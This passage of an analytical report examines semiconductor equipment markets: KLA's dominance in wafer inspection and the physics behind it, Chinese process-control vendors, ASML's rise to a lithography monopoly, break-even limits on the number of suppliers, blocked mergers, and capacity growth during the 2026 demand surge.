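| Optical patterned-wafer inspection | Finds defects among printed patterns | KLA, by a wide margin | Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech; Onto and Camtek for larger defects, mainly in packaging |
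| Unpatterned-wafer inspection | Finds particles and scratches on bare wafers and plain films | KLA, by a wide margin | Hitachi High-Tech |
| Electron-beam inspection and review | Finds very small defects or takes close-up pictures of them | Applied Materials, ASML (HMI) and KLA | Hitachi High-Tech |
| Overlay metrology | Measures the alignment between two layers | KLA and ASML | Onto |
| Film and optical dimension metrology | Works out thickness and shape from reflected light | KLA, Nova and Onto | Several smaller firms |
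| Critical-dimension microscopes | Measure line widths with an electron beam | Hitachi High-Tech, roughly two-thirds of sales | Applied Materials |
| Mask (reticle) inspection | Finds flaws that the scanner would print on every chip | KLA with ultraviolet light, Lasertec alone with EUV light | NuFlare |

KLA is weakest in critical-dimension microscopes. The product list in its *2025 Letter to Stockholders* doesn't include one. KLA measures line widths optically instead.

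Lasertec's position matters for EUV production. An EUV reticle is a mirror with many thin layers, and a flaw buried in them may barely show up under longer wavelengths. The film that protects the reticle from dust can also block ordinary ultraviolet light. Fabs can still do many checks without EUV light. Statementdog's *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a KLA earnings call transcript, reports that KLA has been gaining share in reticle inspection.

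KLA leads in five of the six main process control segments, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) 53rd Annual JPMorgan Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference summary*. The exception is probably electron-beam tools, but KLA is catching up there. It doubled its revenue from electron-beam inspection and gained seven percentage points of share, according to the same summary.

### How light reveals a defect smaller than its wavelength

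An optical inspection tool only has to detect that one spot on the wafer is slightly brighter or darker than it should be, so it doesn't need a sharp picture of the defect.

The finest detail a lens can separate is roughly the wavelength of the light divided by twice the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a range of angles the lens collects. With 200-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 0.9, the limit is about 110 nanometres. A 15-nanometre defect therefore appears as a faint change in a blurred spot more than seven times its width.

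The change gets weaker very quickly as defects shrink. For a small particle on a smooth surface:

scattered light ∝ d⁶ ÷ λ⁴

Here d is the particle's diameter and λ is the wavelength. A particle half as wide scatters one sixty-fourth as much light. Halving the wavelength would increase the scattered light 16-fold, but the tool would still need to be four times as sensitive to detect it.

KLA's most sensitive patterned-wafer tools use a laser to heat gas into a small ball of plasma, which emits very bright light from the deep ultraviolet to the visible. Engineers choose the wavelengths at which a particular defect stands out best from the surrounding films. The optics have to focus all these wavelengths accurately, which is difficult because glass bends each one by a different amount.

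The wafer moves continuously under the lens. To avoid blurring, the sensor passes its signal from one row of pixels to the next at the same speed as the moving image. Many rows therefore collect light from each spot in turn, so the tool can scan quickly and still detect weak signals.

A computer then compares the same spot on neighbouring dies, the areas of the wafer that will become separate chips. If one die differs from both its neighbours, the defect is probably on that die. This comparison misses a flaw in the reticle that appears in every die, so fabs also have to inspect the reticles. In memory chips, the computer can also compare repeating cells within one die, which reveals such a flaw if it affects only some of the cells.

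The last problem is false alarms. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, which is about 28 trillion pixels if each is 50 nanometres wide. Suppose the only disturbance is random noise that follows a bell curve, and the tool flags every pixel more than five standard deviations brighter than expected. It would report about 8 million false defects per wafer. A threshold of seven standard deviations would cut this to about 36, but the tool would miss many real defects that give weak signals.

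Real wafers are harder to inspect than this example because they also have slightly rough lines and small changes in film thickness. Engineers call these genuine but usually harmless differences nuisance defects. They examine a sample of flagged spots with an electron microscope, label them, and use the labels to tune the software. Two tools with equally good optics can therefore give very different results if one company has better software or has seen more of the relevant defects.

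### Why electron beams haven't replaced light

An electron beam can show details a few nanometres wide. It can also reveal some electrical faults, because a contact that doesn't connect to the layer below charges up differently and changes brightness in the image. Its drawback is speed. Ignoring the time needed to move and align the wafer:

time per wafer = wafer area ÷ (pixel width² × pixels per second)

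The pixel widths and rates below are round numbers for illustration.

| Tool | Pixel width | Pixels per second | Time to scan a whole wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, faster setting | 100 nm | 10 billion | 12 minutes |
| Optical, more sensitive setting | 50 nm | 10 billion | 47 minutes |
| One electron beam | 10 nm | 100 million | 82 days |
| 25 electron beams | 10 nm | 2.5 billion | 3.3 days |

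Halving the pixel width quadruples the scan time. An electron-beam tool could scan faster with a stronger beam, but electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam spreads out and blurs the image. Using several beams partly avoids this problem. ASML has developed a tool with 25 beams, but at these settings a tool would need 2,500 to match the 47-minute optical scan.

A single electron beam covers about 36 square millimetres in an hour, or 0.05% of the wafer. Fabs therefore usually scan large areas optically and use electron beams for close-ups or for small areas where they expect defects. According to Quartr's conference summary, optical inspection is still dominant but electron-beam inspection is growing faster. KLA's lead in optical tools would be worth less if electron-beam tools became hundreds of times faster, but using 25 beams doesn't come close to that increase.

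### Which advantages could a rival reproduce?

In KLA's *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Richard Wallace said process control is hard to enter because of the many low-volume products, the algorithms, the experience with leading-edge customers and KLA's 1,600–1,700 applications engineers, who help customers set up and use the tools. Wallace was talking to investors, so he may have overstated KLA's advantages, but other evidence supports some of his reasons.

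A rich company could probably reproduce KLA's optics and light source with enough time. Applied Materials and Hitachi High-Tech already sell optical inspection tools, so the basic methods aren't secret. A rival may have to design around KLA's 8,500 patents, but KLA says no single patent is essential to its business. A newcomer would also have to find suppliers for the most precise parts, some of which KLA gets from a single company.

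Applied Materials' record suggests that outspending KLA on research isn't enough to catch up with it. Applied spends more than twice as much on research as KLA, although across many more kinds of machine. Its share of the process control market fell from 11.1% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.

**KLA's experience with customers' defects** is the main source of its advantage, according to Smiley (2026) in *KLA Corporation (KLAC)*, the University of Iowa analysis that puts KLA's share at about 60%. Smiley argues that a competitor can build an inspection tool but cannot replicate 30 years of data from TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

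This probably overstates the value of old data. Chipmakers guard information about their defects, so KLA can't freely pool it. Defects from a 1990s process also reveal little about a 2-nanometre transistor. Continuing work with leading-edge customers, which Wallace stressed, seems more important. TSMC accounted for more than 10% of KLA's revenue in each of the three financial years to June 2025. Working with customers like TSMC lets KLA test its software on new kinds of defect years before most other companies encounter them.

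A newcomer could buy part of this advantage. If an applications engineer costs $200,000 a year, a team the size of KLA's would cost about $330 million annually. But the newcomer would also need TSMC to grant access to its development wafers, and TSMC has little reason to spend its engineers' time on a weaker tool.

KLA's broad product range lets it spread the cost of stages, sensors and software over many tools. The whole process control market was worth $12.9 billion in 2025, less than the $18.5 billion that CSET gives for dry etch alone in 2024, and it is divided among many different machines. If one type of inspection tool had sales of $500 million a year, and a newcomer won 20% of them and spent 15% of that revenue on research, it would have a research budget of $15 million a year. At that rate, it would take 20 years to fund a tool that cost $300 million to develop.

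KLA's growth in advanced packaging, which joins several chips in one unit, shows how useful this breadth can be. Its share of process control for packaging quadrupled in four years, according to Quartr's investor day summary, even though Onto and Camtek already had established products for packaging. MarketBeat reports that KLA became the largest supplier for advanced wafer-level packaging in 2025. A government could pay for a similarly broad range if it didn't expect a quick return, but a private investor would have more trouble justifying the cost.

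KLA has more than 57,000 tools in use, according to Smiley, who argues that a chipmaker that switches vendors has to requalify hundreds of process steps. KLA's service business brought in $2.7 billion in the year to June 2025, over 75% of it from recurring contracts.

Switching to a new inspection tool is probably easier than switching to a new etcher. An inspection tool doesn't change the wafer, so a fab can scan the same wafers with the old tool and the new one and compare the results. A bad etcher ruins the wafers used to test it. But two inspection tools won't report the same number of defects, so engineers have to reset their alarm limits and learn which new signals matter.

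A cheaper tool is also a poor bargain if it misses important defects. 24/7 Wall St. values a 25-wafer batch of 3-nanometre chips at $544,000, so a $20 million inspection tool would pay for itself by saving 37 batches. A newcomer could build a service network over time, but it would need to sell good tools first. KLA's installed base therefore does more to preserve its lead than it did to create it.

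KLA spent $399 million on research in the June 2026 quarter. A well-funded competitor could match that, and Applied and ASML both have larger research budgets. KLA's advantage is that it concentrates on process control, while Applied also funds etching, deposition and other businesses.

KLA Instruments, which began operating in 1975, merged in 1997 with Tencor Instruments, which began in 1976. KLA Instruments was strong in patterned-wafer and reticle inspection, while Tencor was strong in unpatterned-wafer inspection and film measurement. The merger explains much of the early breadth of KLA's product line, but not why both companies already had good products.

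A rival with enough money could repeat KLA's strategy of combining product lines through acquisitions, though competition authorities might object, as they did before Lam and KLA abandoned their planned merger in 2016. Onto was formed by a merger of two process control companies in 2019 and is still far smaller than KLA, so combining product lines doesn't guarantee a similar result.

### Chinese process control companies

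Lin and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies won only about 10% of China's spending on inspection and metrology in 2025. That is less than half the companies' share of all equipment purchases, which was about 23% by value according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026).

Similarly, process control isn't among the six segments in which CSET found that China gained world market share between 2019 and 2024. CSET's update with 2025 data, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), highlights gains in ion implanters, deposition tools, and etch and clean tools.

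Four companies make up much of the domestic supply. Most of the information about their tools comes from the companies themselves and dates from 2025 or earlier, so the table may understate their progress in 2026.

| Company | Main tools | Processes served |
|---|---|---|
| Skyverse, Shenzhen | Unpatterned and patterned-wafer inspection, film and overlay metrology | Mainly 28 nm and older; its most sensitive patterned-wafer tools were in customer tests |
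| Jingce, Wuhan | Film and optical dimension metrology, electron-beam review, patterned-wafer inspection | Some metrology at 7 nm; optical inspection at 14 nm |
| RSIC, Shanghai | Film and optical dimension metrology | 28 nm logic and 3D NAND |
| Dongfang Jingyuan, Beijing | Electron-beam inspection, critical-dimension microscopes | Mainly 28 nm and older |

Jingce's delivery of metrology equipment for one 7-nanometre step shows that Chinese companies can enter parts of this market, but it isn't evidence that its tools can control a whole production line. No Chinese company is known to have an optical inspection tool in volume use at the leading edge. There is also a large gap in the inspection of advanced reticles, and no Chinese company is known to sell a machine that inspects reticles with EUV light.

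KLA's sales are good evidence that Chinese fabs still prefer its tools. China provided 33% of KLA's revenue in the year to June 2025, according to Smiley, or about $4 billion. Skyverse's total revenue in 2024 was roughly $190 million, about a twentieth of that.

Chinese suppliers may have a better chance with fabs that can't buy from KLA. An analyst on KLA's July 2026 call assumed that Chinese memory makers under import bans now spend most of their process control budget locally, but gave no figures. Wallace replied that KLA does well "whenever there is fair competition and we're allowed to compete". Customers that can buy from KLA also have some reason to look elsewhere, because its deliveries take about a year on average and up to two years for certain products.

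### Closer to the scanner or the etcher?

A high-end optical inspection tool is more like an EUV scanner than an etch tool. Its main parts have to work as one system, and a newcomer can't buy the complete core from a supplier.

Chipmakers also depend on KLA for inspection tools much as they depend on ASML for scanners. Smiley reports that KLA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 60.9% in the 2025 financial year, compared with 48.7% at both Applied and Lam. ASML's is a little over 50%. KLA's higher margin suggests that competition is weak, though it doesn't prove that KLA's tools are harder to copy than ASML's, because software and small production runs also affect margins.

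The time Chinese companies have taken to develop their tools fits this view. Skyverse started in 2014, and its most sensitive patterned-wafer tools were still in customer tests about 11 years later. AMEC had an etcher approved for 20-nanometre flash memory nine years after the company started. Skyverse also had less access to leading foreign fabs than AMEC did, so the difference isn't purely technical.

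KLA's inspection tools are arguably easier to duplicate than EUV scanners. Applied and Hitachi already sell working alternatives to KLA's optical tools, whereas only ASML sells EUV scanners. A new company can start by inspecting bare wafers or 28-nanometre chips and earn money before it attempts the hardest inspections. Lasertec, a much smaller company than KLA, won the market for inspecting reticles with EUV light, although it already had decades of experience with reticles.

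A fab can also compensate for a weaker inspection tool by scanning more slowly. If the light source is a quarter as bright, scanning at a quarter of the speed collects the same amount of light, so four such tools could inspect as many wafers as one brighter tool. Slower scanning reduces random noise but not the nuisance signals from rough lines and uneven films. The fab would need better software or more electron-beam checks to deal with those.

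On balance, the best optical patterned-wafer inspection tools and EUV-light reticle inspection tools are closer to EUV scanners in how hard they are to duplicate, though somewhat easier. Tools for film metrology, overlay and inspection of older chips are closer to etchers, because newcomers can enter these markets one application at a time. A country that wanted to replace KLA completely would need both groups, and the hardest tools would probably take it well over a decade without help from a leading-edge fab.

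## Why did lithography shrink to one leading supplier, and could process equipment follow?

Lithography shrank to one leading supplier mainly because each new kind of scanner cost far more to develop than the last, and the best scanner could win orders for most of the difficult layers on a chip. Whole categories of process equipment are unlikely to follow, because a company that leads in one etch or deposition step can be weak in another. For some individual steps, though, chipmakers already depend on one or two suppliers.

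### Four new leaders by 1986

The first lithography machines, called aligners, held a patterned mask against the wafer and shone light through it. Kulicke and Soffa sold the first successful one in 1965, but other companies had taken its place by 1974. For *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Henderson and Clark collected data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. They found that the machine's design changed four times, and each time a new company took the lead.

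| Machine | How it prints | Leader | Leader's share of sales up to 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt | 44% |
| Proximity aligner | The mask sits just above the wafer | Canon | 67% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the pattern in a moving strip | Perkin-Elmer | 78% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens prints one small area at a time | GCA | 55% |
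| Second-generation stepper | A larger lens prints, and the machine realigns at each area | Nikon | 70% |

Perkin-Elmer, an American optics company, entered the lithography market in 1974. Contact aligners damaged masks and left dirt on wafers, so often only 10–20% of the chips worked. Word spread that about 70% of Intel's chips worked when it used Perkin-Elmer's machine, according to Chip History's *Perkin Elmer*.

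GCA, also American, launched the first commercial stepper in 1976 and held almost the whole market for a few years. Nikon released its own stepper in 1980, after a joint research project between the Japanese government and industry. Nikon led in Japan by 1983 and worldwide by 1990, according to Chuma's *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*. Nikon and Canon together held 70–75% of the world market until about 1995.

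### Why the leaders kept losing

Henderson and Clark's explanation is that the parts of the machine changed little but the way they had to work together changed a lot, which they call architectural innovation. A company that has made one design for years organises its engineers around that design's parts, and they learn which interactions between parts they can ignore. When the design changes, some of those interactions start to matter.

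Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the contact aligners in 1973, the year it added a proximity mode to its machine. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer hardly affects the result, because the two touch during exposure. In a proximity aligner, the gap has to be exact across the whole wafer. Kasper only slightly modified its old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, it blamed errors elsewhere in their processing, the usual cause with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's proximity aligner and dismissed it as a copy of their own, because they didn't think the redesigned gap mechanism was important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

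GCA also called Nikon's stepper a copy at first. GCA's engineers worked in separate groups for each component, so few were responsible for understanding how Nikon had combined the optics with the rest of the machine. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that other problems contributed to these failures. Kasper, for example, changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s.

This account explains why leaders lost their position, but not why the industry ended up with one company. If anything, frequent design changes should keep a market open to newcomers.

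### How ASML overtook Nikon

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and ASM International, and nearly closed in 1988. It had too little money to make its own optics and motors, so it bought them and designed its machines as separate modules. In *How ASML took over the world*, Hacker reports that Nikon's machine was more precise than ASML's first successful one, the PAS 5500 of 1991. But engineers could repair the ASML machine quickly by swapping modules, which helped persuade IBM to buy it.

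Chuma argues that modular development became more valuable as scanners became more complicated. ASML's machines of 2000 had more than six times as many processors as those of 1989, and about eight times as many sensors and motors. No small group of engineers could understand a whole machine, and Chuma thinks ASML coordinated its specialists and suppliers better than Nikon and Canon did. Many Japanese specialists instead blamed the decline of Japanese chipmakers, which were Nikon's and Canon's main customers. Both explanations are plausible, but the second can't explain why Nikon next chose the wrong technology.

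By about 2000, scanners using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres were reaching their limit. Nikon worked on a 157-nanometre light source, but ordinary lens glass absorbs that light, so Nikon needed lenses of calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that is expensive to polish. ASML kept the 193-nanometre light and developed immersion scanners, which pass it through water before it reaches the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength by a factor of about 1.44, to 134 nanometres. ASML therefore got a shorter effective wavelength than Nikon's new source would have provided, without needing a new laser.

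ASML launched its first immersion machine in 2003, and Nikon gave up on 157-nanometre lithography in 2005. ASML's scanners also measured one wafer while exposing another, so they printed more wafers per hour. Nikon evidently could not keep its customers even with a price 45% lower. Hacker says ASML could charge $55 million when a comparable Nikon machine cost $30 million.

### Who could join the American EUV programme

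American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV. When the government cut their funding, Intel organised a consortium called EUV LLC in 1997 to pay for the work. Its members committed $250 million and received rights to the results.

The consortium needed a company to turn the research into scanners. Nikon had half of the world lithography market, while American suppliers had less than 10%. In January 1998 the consortium was negotiating a licence with Nikon, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a report for the US Congress (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998). Critics objected that taxpayers had paid for the original research and that Nikon could use it to drive its American competitors out of business. The government wouldn't allow Japanese companies to have a licence.

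That left Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which had taken over Perkin-Elmer's lithography business. SVG had about 5% of the market, and the chipmakers didn't want to depend on such a small supplier. They admitted ASML in June 1999, despite objections from American toolmakers. Arthur Zafiropoulo, who ran the lithography company Ultratech, had predicted that handing the work to foreign companies would eventually destroy the American lithography business, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*.

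ASML promised to build an American factory, share its European EUV research and buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers, as VerWey recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024). Hacker says the promise on parts applied only to machines sold in the United States, and that nobody enforced it. The chipmakers had brought in ASML to get a second supplier, but ASML bought SVG in 2001 and within two years of joining was the only scanner maker in the consortium.

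Being shut out of EUV LLC probably hurt Nikon and Canon, but it didn't stop them from working on EUV. Japan had its own programmes, and one reported a prototype in 2002. Intel bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds in 2003, partly to keep Nikon committed to EUV. In 2007, only a year after ASML shipped its prototypes, Nikon said its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and a Japanese research venture. The former head of EUV LLC nevertheless attributes the lack of competition in EUV to the ban on licences for Japanese companies.

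### Nikon and Canon drop out

Canon stopped developing EUV in 2009 and later turned to nanoimprint. Nikon stopped in 2011. It had also spent years on lithography using electron beams and 157-nanometre light before abandoning both in 2005. The expected price of an EUV machine had risen from $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010, and no machine was fast enough for production.

ASML was short of money too. In 2012 Intel agreed to invest $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, most of it for a combined 23% of ASML's shares. The three chipmakers would normally have preferred two suppliers, but Nikon had already stopped developing EUV machines. Splitting the money to bring Nikon back might have left both companies with unfinished machines. As shareholders, the chipmakers would also get back part of any monopoly profit ASML made from them.

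EUV broke the earlier pattern. It changed the light source, optics and mask at once, and changes that large often ruin an established leader. ASML survived partly because it had always bought its most difficult parts from specialists, so it had less old technology of its own to protect.

| Year | ASML's share of the lithography market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Under 10% | Chuma |
| 1995 | 14% | Chuma |
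| 2000 | About 30% | Chuma |
| 2005 | 53% | Hacker |
| 2010 | About two-thirds | Hacker |
| About 2024 | Roughly 90% | VerWey |

CSET's market data put the Netherlands' 2024 share lower, at 79%, perhaps because they include more of the simpler machines that Japanese companies still sell. Nikon has almost disappeared from the advanced end of the market. In its 2026 financial year, it sold three dry 193-nanometre scanners and no immersion scanners (van Gerven, 2026, *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*). ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025.

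### How many firms can break even?

A simple calculation shows why development costs limit the number of suppliers:

largest number of firms = (M × Q × T) ÷ F

M is the money a company has left from each machine after paying to build, sell and support it. Q is the number of machines all companies together sell each year, T is the number of years the machine stays on sale, and F is the development cost each company has to pay.

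ASML had spent $6.5 billion on EUV research by 2017, when it shipped ten machines for more than $100 million each, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard*. If each sale left $45 million to recover research spending, ten machines a year for ten years would bring in $4.5 billion, too little for even one company to break even. Thirty a year would bring in $13.5 billion, enough for two companies. Both estimates are too generous because investors also want a return. At 10% a year, a dollar spent ten years before the first sale has to bring back about $2.60. Nikon's decision to leave EUV in 2011 therefore looks reasonable, since it couldn't know how many machines chipmakers would buy.

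The same calculation doesn't explain why there was still only one supplier in 2025. ASML sold 48 EUV scanners that year for an average of about $270 million each. With 45% of the price left over, ten years of such sales would provide about $58 billion, nearly nine times the $6.5 billion development cost.

The economist John Sutton's distinction between two kinds of sunk cost, meaning money a company can't get back if it leaves the market, helps explain why lithography shrank to one leading supplier. Some sunk costs are exogenous, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. That price stays the same when the market doubles, so there is room for twice as many firms. Other sunk costs are endogenous, because companies choose how much to spend on research or advertising to beat one another. Leaders in a market that has doubled can afford to double their research, and smaller rivals have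 to match them or fall behind, so the market grows without making room for more firms.

Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested this across many markets in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* and confirmed most of the predictions. Concentration could fall lower in markets with exogenous costs, and it fell faster as those markets grew. Sutton's theory sets a minimum level of concentration, which a market can exceed but shouldn't fall below.

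ASML's spending fits the endogenous case. Its research budget had passed $1 billion a year by 2015, more than double the 2010 figure, and has since grown about fivefold. A rival has to match ASML's current spending, so the useful comparison is between annual sales and annual research spending.

The table assumes that 45% of sales is left over in every market. It counts half of ASML's research budget toward EUV, half of Lam's toward etch and all of KLA's toward process control. In the last three rows, the sales figures are invented and the research figures are rough guesses based on Lam's spending per product line.

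| Market | Yearly sales | Left to pay for research | Research each firm needs | Firms that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | $13.1 billion | $5.9 billion | $2.65 billion | 2 |
| All dry etch | $18.5 billion | $8.3 billion | $1.05 billion | 7 |
| All process control | $12.9 billion | $5.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 4 |
| Etching the deepest memory holes | $1.5 billion | $0.68 billion | $0.3 billion | 2 |
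| One type of deposited film | $0.6 billion | $0.27 billion | $0.14 billion | 1 |
| One type of inspection tool | $0.5 billion | $0.23 billion | $0.14 billion | 1 |

The EUV market could support two companies only if they kept ASML's current prices. If competition cut prices by 20%, the money left over would fall from $5.9 billion to $3.3 billion, which would support only one company. A private investor who expected this would not enter the market, even before counting the cost of catching up.

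The etch market can support about seven companies, and six matter today: the four established vendors plus NAURA and AMEC. The process control market can support four, so research costs alone don't explain why KLA is so far ahead. Its access to leading-edge fabs probably matters more.

### What keeps several etch and deposition companies in business

The main protection against process equipment shrinking to one leading supplier is that fabs need many different etch and deposition steps. A scanner with better resolution and alignment is better for every critical layer, so customers rank all scanners on much the same scale. Etchers have no such common scale, because a chamber that cuts deep holes in oxide may be useless for trimming a transistor gate. One company can therefore lead in the first task and another in the second. Sutton extended the theory to research-intensive industries in a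 second book, *Technology and Market Structure* (reviewed by Times Higher Education in *Technological concentrations*, 2000). The extended theory allows for heavy research spending without high concentration when research on one product does little to improve the others.

Each process tool also costs less to develop than a scanner, which helps more than one supplier stay in the market. A company that misjudges one generation of etch tools may lose a few hundred million dollars, whereas Nikon lost its place at the leading edge after a series of poor decisions about scanners.

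Chipmakers also want a second supplier to keep prices down, but this motive is weaker than toolmakers suggest. Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, is relying on that motive to sell cheaper 193-nanometre scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*. Yet customers let Nikon's sales shrink almost to nothing when its machines fell behind. Intel once placed 80% of Nikon's orders for these scanners, so Nikon's survival as a second source depended largely on one customer. A second source is easier to keep in etch, where a chipmaker can give it a few process steps and leave the rest to the leader.

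Licensing can also reduce market concentration. *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure* (Anderson and Sheldon, 2011) added licences to Sutton's model for agricultural biotechnology. Concentration fell, but it stayed above a minimum level even in very large markets. If the result carries over to lithography, a licence from EUV LLC to Nikon would have improved the odds of a second EUV supplier without guaranteeing one.

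### Concentration within single steps

PVD is the process tool market that most clearly resembles lithography. Applied Materials dominated it in 2003, and American companies still do. NAURA has recently made real gains, but the two decades of open competition before that produced no strong rival.

Lam and Tokyo Electron are the two main suppliers of tools for etching the deepest memory holes, and the isotropic etch for gate-all-around transistors has only one main supplier. For making EUV masks, VerWey lists two suppliers of deposition tools for mask blanks, Veeco and Applied Materials, and two of mask etchers, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. A chipmaker with an EUV scanner therefore also depends on other tools that have only one or two main suppliers.

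These positions are less secure than ASML's because strong companies in related markets could compete for them. Tokyo Electron, for example, already makes etch tools and could build on that business to challenge Lam in cold etching. No company other than ASML has a comparable starting point for EUV.

However, large companies benefit from having related products. In the table, a deposition product with sales of $600 million supports only one firm. A company that already sells 15 other products can reuse its platform and service network, so it needs less new money for the 16th than a specialist. The likely result is a handful of broad companies that each dominate some steps, and fewer and fewer specialists.

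### Two mergers that regulators stopped

Toolmakers have tried to consolidate further. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, which had 2014 revenue of about $9 billion and $6 billion respectively, abandoned a planned merger in April 2015 after the US Department of Justice rejected their proposed remedy for the loss of competition. The department's *Applied Materials Inc. and Tokyo Electron Ltd. Abandon Merger Plans* describes them as the two largest competitors able to develop and supply non-lithography chipmaking equipment in high volume. The department was especially worried about equipment for future chips.

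That concern about future chips matters because the two companies often sold different tools. Selling a product line can fix an overlap in today's market, but it doesn't create another company with the engineers and money to attempt the next difficult step. The announcement gives no market shares for individual tools, so we can learn little from it about which steps would have lost competition. Applied Materials (2015) confirms that the companies had offered the same remedy to all the regulators involved.

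Lam and KLA abandoned their merger in 2016 for a different reason. They didn't compete much, but Lam's competitors used KLA's inspection and metrology tools to develop their own machines. The US Department of Justice's *Lam Research Corp. and KLA-Tencor Corp. Abandon Merger Plans* says that Lam could have held back its rivals by delaying their access to those tools. Lam could then have extended KLA's dominance in inspection to etch and deposition. An export ban on KLA's tools could slow Chinese toolmakers in much the same way.

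The two cases suggest that process equipment has several large suppliers partly because governments insisted on it. Without the Justice Department, the second- and third-largest companies in etch might now belong to larger groups. Regulators were more lenient with lithography. The American government reviewed ASML's purchase of SVG on national security grounds and allowed it on the condition that ASML sell SVG's Tinsley optics business. Regulators have not blocked every merger in process equipment, though, and they let Lam buy Novellus in 2012.

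### Is China reversing the trend or creating a separate market?

So far, Chinese toolmakers have mostly created a separate market, so world market shares overstate the change for chipmakers outside China. Suppose four foreign companies each have a quarter of the etch market, and two Chinese companies then each take 15% of sales in China, which accounts for 41% of the world's equipment spending. The two would then have 12% of world sales, and the industry would appear to have six suppliers, but a fab in Taiwan or Arizona would still have four. This is close to the real situation, since Chinese etch companies sell mostly at home.

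Competition inside China has increased. Some Chinese vendors exist only because the state and protected customers support them, so the break-even limit doesn't fully apply yet. If that support shrinks, mergers seem likely.

A closed Chinese market could probably support its own etch industry. At 41% of world sales, it would leave about $3.4 billion a year for research, enough for three companies to each spend as much on etch research as Lam does. But if Chinese fabs bought half as many EUV scanners as ASML sells now, at the same price, the money left for research would barely match ASML's EUV research budget. Lower salaries would help, but the state would probably still have to pay for catching up.

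Separation could make the rest of the world's market more concentrated. If foreign companies lost all their sales in China but still spent as much on research, the number of etch companies that could break even would fall from seven to four, and from two to one for the deepest memory holes. They might cut research instead, which would let more companies survive but slow their progress.

Chinese toolmakers would start to reverse the concentration of suppliers worldwide if fabs that can buy any tool chose Chinese ones. The closest example is that Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly tested AMEC's etchers, but only for use in factories in China.

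## In a demand surge, do many vendors expand faster than one?

Process toolmakers did not clearly expand faster than ASML in 2026, when AI caused demand for chipmaking equipment to surge. ASML's revenue grew about as fast as that of the largest process toolmakers. Etch and deposition companies supplied a lot of extra capacity, but waiting times for their tools still doubled. There is no public evidence that chipmakers switched vendors to get tools sooner. The process toolmakers may pull ahead by 2028, because Applied Materials plans to expand faster than ASML.

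### ASML's expansion

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it had the capacity to make about 65 standard EUV scanners that year, 48% more than the 44 it shipped in 2025. It planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for immersion scanners.

| Scanner | 2025 shipments | 2026 capacity | 2027 plan | 2028, with another 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
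| Standard EUV | 44 | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |
| Immersion | 131 | About 130 | About 170 | About 220 |

ASML had earlier planned for at least 60 EUV scanners in 2026 and about 80 in 2027. Its new plan added only about five a year in the short term, even though demand was rising quickly.

Earlier preparation also contributed to the jump from 44 to 65. *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid-era chip boom. ASML responded by preparing extra capacity that it could activate when needed, and it was activating that capacity in 2026.

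TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a scanner used to spend about 22 weeks in ASML's cleanrooms and that the company is now aiming for 15 or 16. ASML plans to run fewer tests, use research space for production and remove bottlenecks at its suppliers. At 15.5 weeks per scanner, the same floor space could produce 42% more machines. That is more than the 30% ASML plans to add in 2027, so parts are probably a tighter limit than floor space. Zeiss, for example, still needs months to make each mirror.

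ASML doesn't expect even this expansion to meet demand. In April, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". By July, customers had booked nearly all its EUV capacity through 2027 (Sterling and Vifflin, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, 2026). In October, Fouquet said planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026).

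Fouquet didn't say how large the gap would be. ASML is looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing scanners print more wafers per hour, so printing capacity can grow faster than the number of scanners.

### Growth at the other toolmakers

ASML's revenue for the September quarter was 55% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). Lam's revenue grew at almost the same rate. Applied's did too, in a quarter that ended a month later, based on Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). KLA's revenue grew more slowly (KLA, 2026).

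| Company | Quarter ended | Revenue | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | September 2026 | €11.7 billion | 55% |
| Lam Research | September 2026 | About $8.2 billion | 54% |
| Applied Materials | October 2026 | $10.4 billion | 53% |
| KLA | September 2026 | $4.1 billion | 29% |

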